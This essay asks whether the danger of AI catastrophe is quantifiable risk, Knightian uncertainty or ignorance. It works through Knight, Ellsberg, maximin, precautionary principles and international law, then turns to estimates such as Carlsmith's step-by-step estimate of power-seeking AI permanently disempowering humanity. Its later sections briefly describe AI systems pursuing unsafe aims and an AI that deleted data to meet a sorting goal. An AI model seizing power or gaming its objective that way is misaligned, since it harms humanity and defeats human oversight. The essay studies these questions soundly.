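# Classifying advanced AI risk as quantifiable risk, Knightian uncertainty or ignorance

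## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance: what the three words mean

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or harm of comparable scale and permanence, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody has observed one, and people who have thought about the subject for years disagree about how likely it is. Many also disagree about whether anyone can give it a usable probability. Some treat the danger as a risk with a probability that better research can refine. Others think people can describe the outcome but have no sound basis for putting odds on it. Still others worry that the worst effects may be ones nobody has yet thought to describe. Economists and decision theorists call these conditions risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and were debating them long before anyone applied the terms to AI.

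Two regulators who agree about all the benefits of letting a company train a much more powerful AI system could still reach opposite decisions because they classify the danger differently. A regulator with a trustworthy probability of catastrophe can compare the expected values of permission and refusal (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, all added up). Without that probability, the regulator cannot calculate the expected values and may turn to a rule such as maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A regulator who does not know all the possible outcomes cannot even be sure of having found the worst one.

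In everyday English, "risk" and "uncertainty" are close to synonyms. "Radical uncertainty", a popular phrase in the AI debate, is even less precise. Some writers use it to mean that we lack probabilities, some that we lack a full list of possible outcomes, and some both.

### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight complained that people used "risk" sometimes for a quantity they could measure and sometimes for something quite different. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". He used the distinction to explain business profit. A champagne maker knows that a roughly constant share of bottles will burst, so the breakage is a cost that customers end up paying. Insurers can treat fires in much the same way by pooling many buildings. Competition can take account of hazards like these as it does of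 wages, so Knight concluded that they cannot explain profit and that only uncertainty can.

Knight described three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to calculate it, as anyone can do for the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. The second is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires, because nobody can calculate from first principles the chance that a building burns down. The third is to estimate it, as a manufacturer does when deciding whether to enlarge a factory, with no way to calculate it and too few similar cases to count. The manufacturer will still form an opinion of the odds, and a second opinion about how far to trust the first. Knight allowed that such an opinion can be expressed as a fraction, as a probability is, but he thought it lacked the objective basis of the other two.

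Knight defines risk as a situation in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group to form. Later writers use a simpler definition. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) takes Knightian uncertainty to exist when people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He mentions artificial intelligence as a possible case.

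Knight's text gives less support than its reputation suggests to the idea that people should decide differently when they lack odds. Knight wrote that in a single isolated case, a person acts on the best available opinion whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. He added that sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, since they face many gambles over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. A decision that stakes the survival of humanity looks like an extreme instance of that exception.

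There is a second reason to cite Knight carefully. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) object to people who cite him as an authority for the view that nobody can use probability where uncertainty is unmeasurable. They point out that Knight was particularly interested in pooling and insurance, and that a century of work on probability has followed. They also argue that the usual complaint, that such probabilities are subjective, applies just as much to any other way of quantifying the same doubt. This seems right as far as it goes. Knight supplies a vocabulary, but it takes further argument to show that AI catastrophe falls under "uncertainty" or that anything follows if it does.

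### Keynes, and the date of a famous sentence

The other standard source is John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of the previous year. Keynes arranged examples on a rough scale of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote "We simply do not know" about these, and saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability.

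Keynes described three habits people rely on when they have to act anyway. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, trust that current prices and opinions already reflect what is coming, or copy everybody else. He thought these habits were flimsy and liable to give way suddenly. He was writing about investment and interest rates, but the first habit also appears in the argument that new technologies will not destroy humanity because none has yet.

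The famous sentence in this passage appears on page 214 of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* for February 1937. Some writers, including Sunstein, date the passage to 1921, the year of Knight's book. They are probably confusing it with Keynes's book on probability, which opens with the chapter *The meaning of probability* (1921).

That earlier book contains another idea useful for AI. In a chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Two engineers might both give a bridge a 1% chance of failing, one after a glance and the other after reading forty years of inspection records. The second engineer's estimate has far more weight. Keynes thought weight was hard to measure, and that people can compare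 the weights of two arguments only in a limited set of cases.

### One urn, three versions

If an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a person wins $100 for drawing red, the outcomes and their odds are both known. This is risk, and the bet has an expected value of $50. If the urn still holds 100 balls, all red or black, but anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could be red, the possible outcomes are the same but their odds are unknown. This is Knightian uncertainty. In the third case, nobody knows what the urn contains. It might hold green balls, no balls, or something other than balls. A person can still bet on red but cannot list everything that might happen, which is ignorance.

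Knight had used a very similar urn, and supposed that someone who did not know the mix would have to bet as though the colours were equally likely. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg reported that people don't bet this way. When asked which colour they would rather bet on, most people had no preference in either the known or the unknown urn. But when asked which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, most chose the one with known odds, and most chose it again for a bet on black.

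No probabilities can produce that pattern. Let *p* be the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn, so the chance of black is 1 − *p*. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that *p* is below one half, but preferring it when betting on black implies that 1 − *p* is below one half, so *p* is above one half.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He posed hypothetical bets under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he noted that an almost identical experiment by J. S. Chipman strongly supported the finding. Even L. J. Savage, whose axioms of rational choice imply that a person's bets reveal probabilities, wished to violate those axioms when Ellsberg tested him, and still did after reflection. Others, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms, and Howard Raiffa suggested that people might need more drill in obeying them. The result shows that many thoughtful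 people treat unknown odds as different in kind from known odds, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Some economists deny that the distinction is valid at all.

Ellsberg called what people were avoiding "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information behind an estimate, and on how far the sources agree. He expected ambiguity to be high where experts' expectations differ widely, and gave the results of research and development as an example. Ambiguity comes in degrees. When people imagined having drawn two red and two black balls from the urn whose mix was unknown, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but they still preferred the urn whose mix they knew.

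### Bounded uncertainty

Ellsberg's second urn is closer to most real cases than an urn about which people know only the two colours. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, while the chance of drawing black is somewhere between zero and two thirds. This is bounded uncertainty, in which people know the range but not where in it the chance lies. Here too, people tend to prefer exact odds. They often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" (exactly two thirds) to one on "red or yellow" (anything from one third to one). The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse.

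Because probability ranges can be wide or narrow, risk and Knightian uncertainty are the ends of a continuum. In Sunstein's example, a situation is nearly one of risk if the probability of an outcome lies between 1.99% and 2%, and nearly one of pure uncertainty if it lies between 1% and 99%. Knight had already acknowledged "all gradations" between a perfectly uniform group of insurance cases and an absolutely unique judgment, and he doubted that either extreme ever occurs in practice.

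Suppose a hazard threatens 10 million people, and each person's chance of harm is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000. A health ministry should expect between 250 and 500 victims, and it can plan for that. If the range were 1% to 99%, it would have to plan for anything between 100,000 and 9.9 million victims.

When the harm is enormous, though, even a narrow range of probabilities can cover very different expected harms. If the probability of human extinction is between zero and 0.1%, the expected deaths among people now alive range from none to more than eight million. Knowing only that the probability is under 0.1% may therefore settle very little about what to do.

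### When outcomes are missing from the list

Narrowing a range doesn't help with an outcome that nobody has listed. Knight mentioned such outcomes only in passing, when he included among his uncertainties "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) argue that a focus on probability judgments has led to relative neglect of possibilities that people never imagine. They start from the remarks of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, about known and unknown unknowns. In those terms, the mix in the second urn is a known unknown, while the wasp is an unknown unknown for someone who never thought of wasps.

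Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a clear real example of ignorance. Once common in refrigerators and spray cans, they were stable and seemed safer than the substances they replaced. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency study of hazards that regulators were slow to act on, points out that before 1974 people had not recognized even the possibility of an ozone hole, let alone its likelihood. A risk assessment of CFCs in 1960 could have described every hazard it listed correctly and still have missed the damage to the ozone layer.

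The European Environment Agency went further than most writers on the subject and paired each condition with a type of public action:

| Condition | What people know | Example | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Impacts and probabilities | Asbestos and lung disease, from 1965 | Prevention, such as ending exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | Impacts but not probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention, such as cutting exposure to a potential hazard |
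| Ignorance | Neither impacts nor probabilities | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 | Precaution against surprises, such as broad monitoring and avoiding dependence on one technology |

A person can face Knightian uncertainty about whether an AI catastrophe will happen and ignorance about how it might happen. Human extinction is an outcome that anyone can name, so it involves Knightian uncertainty at worst. But some of the ways advanced AI might cause it may be ones nobody has identified. An argument that relies on one of these conditions may therefore fail for the other.

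The European Environment Agency distinguishes ignorance among decision-makers from ignorance shared by all of society. When someone in society has the relevant knowledge but decision-makers lack it, better communication can solve the problem. When nobody has it, society needs research, as well as technologies and institutions that can adapt to surprises.

### Why a probability may be missing, and how that can change

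Even with a complete list of outcomes, we may be unable to determine their odds because the event is one of a kind. There has been no earlier AI catastrophe from which to calculate a frequency. Knight admitted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone can form a class of similar cases by defining "similar" loosely enough. One person might compare advanced AI to past inventions and another to the arrival of a more capable species, and they would get very different frequencies.

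Odds are also hard to estimate when the parts of a system interact, because they can remain unknown for the whole even after every part has been tested. CFCs, for example, were relatively inert in ordinary conditions but behaved very differently in conditions that, as the European Environment Agency notes, the risk appraisal had not considered. For advanced AI, the parts would include the software, the companies competing to sell it, other AI systems and the governments reacting to all of them.

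The sheer number of causes can have the same effect, even when each one is fairly well understood. Knight thought that in practical life the future normally depends on so many factors that nobody seriously tries to account for them all, so people rely on judgment.

These obstacles need not be permanent. Dent and colleagues describe the common distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which study cannot reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which it can. Uncertainty about the result of a single coin toss is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because someone can reduce it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Much of the doubt about AI catastrophe is presumably epistemic, since it concerns how AI systems work and what safeguards can do. Some of it may still be what specialists call deep uncertainty, where people are unlikely to agree on any numbers.

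A hazard can change category as knowledge grows. The European Environment Agency classes the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, as ignorance before 1959 and as risk from 1965. CFCs began to change category in 1974, when a hypothesis about their chemistry identified ozone loss as a possible outcome, although a hypothesis alone does not establish a probability. Learning more can also make people less sure of a probability they thought they knew. Experts were at first confident that antibiotic resistance was unlikely to pass from farm animals to humans, but they gradually qualified that view as they understood more.

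Statistics on asbestos exist because people fell ill and others recorded the cases. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so AI catastrophe can become a risk in Knight's sense only if its probability can be measured from evidence other than past cases.

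## What each catastrophe principle needs to know about probability

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may train a much more powerful AI system. In arbitrary units, with numbers chosen only for illustration, allowing it is worth 100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it leads to catastrophe. Restricting it is worth 40 either way, because society keeps the benefits of weaker systems and avoids the danger.

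| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 |

### Expected value

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of allowing the system is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p*, which simplifies to 100 − 10,100*p*. Restricting is worth 40 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* is 60/10,100, or about 0.59%. The regulator should allow the system if *p* is below this break-even probability and restrict it if *p* is above.

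Two groups of forecasters have given median estimates of 0.38% and 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. At 0.38%, allowing is worth 61.6, more than the 40 from restricting. At 3% it is worth −203, so the regulator should restrict. The regulator doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below 0.59%. A range of 1% to 10% would be enough to decide, but a range of 0.1% to 5% would not, because it includes values on both sides of 0.59%.

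The calculation also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, so two people who agree about the odds can still reach different decisions. If the catastrophe counts as −100,000, the break-even probability drops to about 0.06%, and even the lower forecast favours restriction. For someone who considers extinction infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough to justify restriction.

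Without *p*, the regulator can't calculate the expected value, 100 − 10,100*p*. The economist Milton Friedman denied that a decision-maker ever lacks a probability. Following L. J. Savage, he thought we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The decision implies one, since a regulator who allows the system acts as if *p* were no higher than 0.59%. But we learn very little about AI from how the regulator acts. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and that the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

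The label can therefore depend on what someone thinks of subjective probabilities (numbers that express a degree of belief). Gardiner (2010) points out in *Ethics and climate change* that the UN's climate panel attached probabilities to many of its projections but based most of those probabilities on expert judgment. People who accept such numbers can call climate change a risk, while people who distrust them can call it an uncertainty, even if they agree on the climate science. People could disagree about AI catastrophe in the same way.

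### Equal odds for every outcome

One way to fill the gap is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people with no information about the odds treat all outcomes as equally likely. The table has two outcomes, so each gets a probability of one half. Allowing the system then has an expected value of −4,950, so the regulator restricts it.

But the result depends on how the regulator divides up the outcomes. Suppose an assistant splits "no catastrophe" into 168 columns, according to which industry benefits most. Catastrophe is now one outcome in 169, with a probability of 0.592%, and allowing is worth 40.2, so the regulator allows the system. If the assistant then merges two of the industries, the probability rises to 0.595%, allowing is worth 39.9, and the regulator restricts the system again. Another assistant could split catastrophe into war, engineered disease and loss of control,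 making it three times as likely as a good outcome.

Equal odds make sense for a die because its six faces are physically alike, but a prosperous future and human extinction have no such symmetry. Sunstein calls the principle of assigning equal odds essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the odds have no more reason to assume they are equal than to assume anything else.

### Maximin

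A regulator using maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are −10,000 for allowing and 40 for restricting, and so restricts without using any probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people can use maximin whenever they know the possible outcomes and can rank them from best to worst. They need only the ranking, which is an advantage when nobody can say how many times worse extinction is than a missed cure for cancer.

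The drawback is that nothing else in the table affects the choice. If the payoff for success rises from 100 to a million, maximin still leads to restriction, although expected value would favour allowing the system unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 99%. If instead the payoff for "catastrophe" rises to 39, the regulator still restricts, giving up a possible gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

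Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Their examples usually involve known odds, such as a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that maximin's defenders recommend it for Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that the objection could work when people know that the probability is small, even if they don't know it exactly. This seems right, and it means that the case for maximin weakens once anyone can put a low upper bound on *p*.

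A different problem appears when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and an equal number of lesser disasters, some 90% likely. Eliminating even one of the possible catastrophes might use up the money needed to deal with the likely disasters. The table doesn't show this problem because it includes only one hazard, so the cost of 60 for restricting is counted only once.

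Maximin can even count against precaution when the precaution might fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it but harms animals that drink the water. Losing the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway, at −17, so someone using maximin doesn't add it.

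The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the regulator restricts the system, but another country trains one like it and causes the catastrophe. Society then suffers the catastrophe and has also given up 60, for a total of −10,060. That is worse than −10,000, so a regulator using maximin would now allow the system.

Another rule that needs no probabilities, minimax regret, avoids this result. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Restricting never causes a regret of more than 60, while allowing causes one of 10,040 if restriction would have worked. The regulator chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is to restrict. But to calculate regrets, the regulator needs to know how far apart the outcomes are, not just how they rank.

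### A table with missing columns

Every calculation so far assumes that the columns cover everything that could happen, which is not true under ignorance. Suppose nobody has thought of a future pandemic that only the more powerful AI system could stop. In the missing column, restricting the system might be worth −20,000 and allowing it 100. A regulator using maximin would restrict the system if unaware of this possibility, but would allow it if the column were added, because restricting would then have the worst outcome in the table.

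Expected value doesn't work either, because the regulator has no probability or payoff to enter for an outcome nobody has imagined. Adding a column headed "anything else" is honest, but the regulator can't fill it in, so none of these rules can be applied to the table as it stands.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Few people defend maximin for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He called maximin an unusual rule and thought it plausible in situations with three features:

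- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of.
- The options they reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the argument was strongest when all three were present to the highest degree.

In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for environmental policy, which he called the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. His opening example is a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would presumably give up the extra $50. Gardiner added a requirement that the threat be credible. Without it, anyone could block any activity by inventing a disaster it might cause.

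It isn't obvious how to judge a threat credible without estimating its probability. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version of the precautionary principle also has a plausibility test, proposes looking at the scientific arguments for the threat. He would ask whether the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know, whether it explains anything, and whether there are precedents or analogies. He insists that plausible is different from probable, and that people can find a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible.

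Gardiner's principle therefore has a problem on either reading of "credible". If the word means "not extremely improbable", the principle needs some information about probability, though much less than an expected-value calculation does. If it means only that the threat makes scientific sense, the principle could require expensive precautions against things that almost certainly won't happen. The first reading looks more workable. It also means that people can dispute whether AI catastrophe is credible enough before anyone has estimated its probability.

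Most of the debate has been about the condition on gains. Sunstein objects that it makes the principle trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so. Real precautions are usually expensive, and he points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs a great deal.

Gardiner replies that a loss can be large in dollars and still matter little. Suppose the world could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for some luxury goods. The goods might be worth a great deal of money, but people could reasonably care little about the delay. Another defender, Jonathan Aldred, takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

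Whether the condition holds in the AI table depends on what the numbers represent. If 40 represents a good life for everyone and the extra 60 represents luxuries, it holds. If the extra 60 represents cures for diseases that are killing people now, it doesn't, at least on Gardiner's reading. He thinks settling such questions takes substantial work in ethics, and the table can't replace that work.

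Gardiner also claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a few precautionary practices used in navigation match those intuitions better. Even if Gardiner is right, the intuitions show only that people find the principle attractive, just as Ellsberg's bets showed that people dislike unknown odds.

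### Sunstein's principle, with and without probabilities

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. It gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes people face uncertainty instead of risk. The principle comes in two versions because the first reason applies to dangers that can be assigned probabilities, while the third applies to dangers that can't.

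In the risk version, the regulator knows the probability and calculates the expected value, without ignoring a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. This can justify strong precautions against very improbable events. Sunstein also allows for some extra aversion to catastrophic losses. If the regulator doubles the weight of the −10,000, for example, the break-even probability falls from 0.59% to 0.30%. At a probability of 0.38%, allowing is then worth only 23.6, so the regulator restricts.

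The uncertainty version applies when nobody can give the probabilities. Sunstein thinks maximin can be reasonable in these cases, but he wants regulators to compare the worst cases and consider what they would lose by avoiding them. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would lead to a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator who can easily absorb a $10 million loss might sensibly allow the technology.

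This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It needs more information than maximin does, because the regulator must know at least roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. But it lets the regulator care about the benefits and still take precautions if the worst case is bad enough, which Gardiner's principle allows less readily.

Sunstein thinks the uncertainty version rarely applies in regulation, because pure Knightian uncertainty is rare there and officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he thinks exotic cases arise, and he includes AI among the problems for which strong protective measures can be reasonable when the odds of catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

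### Prevention and precaution in law

International law similarly distinguishes preventing known risks from taking precautions against uncertain ones. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this distinction to human extinction caused by AI.

A narrow duty of prevention covers only dangers for which there is good evidence. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. The risk of AI catastrophe would probably fail that test, because nobody can show that it is immediate.

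Precaution covers more risks. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states fail in their duty of care if they disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". This low threshold is closer to Gardiner's demand for a credible threat than to a probability.

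Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that the International Court of Justice endorsed the 2011 wording in its climate opinion of July 2025. The court also said that states must take more care as harm becomes more probable and more serious. Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* describes the court as unequivocal that the precautionary principle also applies when the science is uncertain.

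Druzin and colleagues sort dangers into three groups: those that scientists agree exist, those they accept as possible without knowing how likely they are, and those whose existence they dispute. They put AI extinction in the third group. Knightian uncertainty would fit better in the second. Their choice is also hard to reconcile with their statement that experts generally agree the risk is above zero.

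The legal categories don't match Knight's because the legal ones depend on how far scientists agree, while Knight's depend on whether anyone has a sound basis for a probability. For example, scientists could all agree that nobody knows the odds, or they could disagree about a danger whose probability one of them had estimated well.

It is also unclear what precaution requires of states. On a weak reading, they are allowed but not required to restrict a suspected danger, and can defend the restriction if another country challenges it under trade law. On a stronger reading, they must act. The most demanding reading puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product is safe before selling it. One argument for this is that the developer may hold most of the relevant information. But in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer a reversal of the burden of proof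 from a precautionary approach.

Druzin and colleagues defend an obligation to act, based partly on the human right to life. They show that courts and UN bodies have accepted duties to address dangers that are neither certain nor imminent, including sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. But the cases they cite come mostly from environmental law and public health, and many involve familiar hazards, such as a reservoir or waste site near homes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. Applying precaution to human extinction caused by future AI systems would be a large further step.

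A government meets the requirement that measures be cost-effective by choosing the cheapest way to get the protection it wants. If a different restriction prevented the catastrophe equally well and was worth 55 instead of 40, the government should choose that one. It would not have to show that the protection was worth the cost, so the requirement doesn't turn the legal principle into an expected-value calculation.

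### When learning more weakens the case for precaution

Suppose the regulator begins with no probability and restricts the AI system. Researchers then establish that the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%. The principles respond differently:

| Principle | What it requires on probability | Response to a reliable figure of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A probability, or a range on one side of 0.59% | Allow |
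| Insufficient reason | No information that favours one outcome over another | No longer applies |
| Maximin without conditions | Nothing | Restrict |
| Gardiner's core principle | No reliable probability, but a credible threat | No longer applies |
| Sunstein's risk version | A probability | Allow, or restrict if catastrophe gets double weight |
| Sunstein's uncertainty version | No usable probability | No longer applies |
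| Legal precaution | Plausible signs of danger despite unsettled science | Duty of prevention may take over |

A regulator who used Gardiner's principle before the research and expected value after it would first restrict the system and then allow it. This looks odd, because the research has confirmed that the system could cause human extinction. If the figure had been 3%, the regulator would have kept the restriction. In this example, learning a reliable probability can lead the regulator to lift the restriction but never to impose one.

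This is often how precaution should work. An engineer may close a bridge after finding a crack and reopen it once an inspection shows that the crack is shallow. The engineer no longer has to allow for the possibility that the bridge is about to collapse, even though the inspection hasn't made it any stronger. Similarly, a regulator who didn't know *p* had to allow for the possibility that it was 20%, and a well-founded figure of 0.38% rules that out. Someone who used expected value throughout would also relax if a trusted estimate fell from 3% to 0.38%.

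Lifting the restriction is harder to defend in some cases. Suppose the regulator had a hunch that the chance was about 0.1% but didn't trust it enough to use it. If research then shows that the true figure is 0.5%, the regulator lifts the restriction even though the danger is five times greater than it suspected. Gardiner could answer that an untrusted hunch was never a usable probability, and that 0.5% is good news compared with not knowing. That answer works only if the regulator had no reason to think the chance was low. If some evidence supported the hunch, the regulator was probably wrong to ignore it completely.

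Switching rules only when an exact probability arrives has a clearer flaw. Suppose researchers show that *p* lies between 0.3% and 0.5% but can't say where. Allowing the system is then worth between 49.5 and 69.7, which is more than the 40 from restricting it at every point in the range. A regulator who kept using maximin because the exact figure was still unknown would restrict the system anyway. To avoid this, the regulator has to use partial information as it comes in.

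The switch also gives people reasons to dispute the label. A company that wants to train the system would benefit from a low estimate that officials accept as reliable, while opponents would benefit from showing that no estimate is reliable. This might do some good if it led companies to pay for serious research into the danger, but it would do harm if officials accepted a weak estimate just because they had no other.

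## Attempts to put a number on AI catastrophe

Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published many probabilities of AI catastrophe, and individual answers range from 0% to 100%. If one of these numbers is well founded, AI catastrophe is a risk in the narrow sense. Rougher numbers might be enough for a regulator to make a decision, provided they all fall on the same side of the regulator's break-even probability, which was 0.59% in the example of the more powerful AI system.

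### Probabilities implied by choices

If we can treat people as having a probability for everything, as Milton Friedman held, then advanced AI risk would count as quantifiable risk. His view relies on a theorem by L. J. Savage. Roughly, if a person's choices among bets are consistent enough, they match the choices of someone who gives every event a probability and maximizes expected value.

An observer can find a person's probability for an event by seeing which bets the person prefers. Suppose a woman can choose between two bets that each pay $100, one if a certain candidate wins an election and the other if she draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. If she prefers the bet on the candidate when 290 of the balls are red, but the bet on the urn when 310 are red, her probability that the candidate will win is about 30%.

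This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would survive to collect the $100. The observer has to look at other choices, which usually reveal much less. A regulator's decision to allow the AI system, for example, reveals only an upper limit on *p*, and even that limit depends on how bad the regulator thinks catastrophe would be.

The social theorist Jon Elster, on whom Sunstein draws, accepted that one can always get someone to give a number. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, for example, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on it. Sunstein thinks AI raises the same problem. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who derive probabilities from past frequencies can't answer, and he sees no good basis for the answers of people who treat probabilities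 as degrees of belief.

A follower of Savage can reply that the regulator has to decide anyway, and that stating a number at least exposes mistakes, such as giving AI extinction a 2% chance by 2050 but a 1% chance by 2100. But estimates of 0.001% and 90% can each satisfy Savage's conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that a probability is well founded. And no single probability can explain the bets of people who always prefer the urn with known odds, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. Calling AI catastrophe a risk in the narrow sense therefore requires some evidence for a particular number.

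### Multiplying the steps

One way to support an estimate is to break the catastrophe into steps that are easier to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He listed six things that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The last column of the table comes from a later survey that used a modified version of his list.

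| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Carlsmith | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities, at an affordable cost | 65% by 2070 | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Systems with safe aims are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the systems a catastrophic task | Not included | 62.5% |
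| Some systems meet conditions in which they do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **18.7%** |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

The probability of each step must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If safe systems turned out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones, for example, that would be bad news about how well people can control AI, so it should also raise the probabilities of the later steps. Someone who multiplied the probabilities they had before learning this would get too low an answer.

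If we lower each of Carlsmith's first five numbers by ten percentage points, the product falls from 5% to 1.8%, and if we raise each by ten points, it rises to 12%. All three results are above the regulator's 0.59%. We would have to lower all five numbers by about twenty points to get below it. A regulator who trusted Carlsmith's numbers to within ten points could therefore decide without knowing the exact probability.

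But Carlsmith's numbers are his own judgments, and the question is why anyone should trust them even that far. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that such estimates can rest on past events. He divides AI extinction into three components and finds precedents for each:

- For the development of AI that surpasses humans in general, people can look at games and other narrow fields in which it already does, and at earlier breakthroughs in AI design.
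- For AI systems that work against human goals, they can look at existing failures. One system, trained to sort data quickly, found that the quickest way was to delete the data.
- For the extinction of a species that has lost its dominant position, they can look at invasive animals, and at humans, who have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

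Tokson then recommends estimating the probability of each component and multiplying.

The precedents make each component easier to believe and may be enough to show that the threat is credible in Gardiner's sense, but it is much harder to derive a percentage from them. We can't infer from an extinction rate 100 times higher than before how likely any particular species is to die out, and a great many species have survived alongside humans. The system that deleted its data shows that AI can pursue the wrong goal, but not how often such a fault would get past developers who were looking for it. Tokson says that people can estimate the danger only roughly, and he recommends maximin, which doesn't use estimates. His argument supports bounded uncertainty better than it supports risk in the narrow sense.

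### Replacing single numbers with spreads

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each step, although he could be far off on any of them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, uses a spread of possible values for each step instead. Its best estimate is about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

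The essay's author, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that somebody would invent AGI and estimated the probability of each of the other steps in the table. The product of their average answers is 18.7%, similar to the 23.2% average they gave when asked directly for the overall probability.

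The estimates behind these averages differ widely. The essay accounts for this with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed for a paper on whether humanity is alone in the universe. It draws one value for each step from the spread of plausible values, multiplies the values to get one possible overall risk, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible risks, more than half of which are below 3%.

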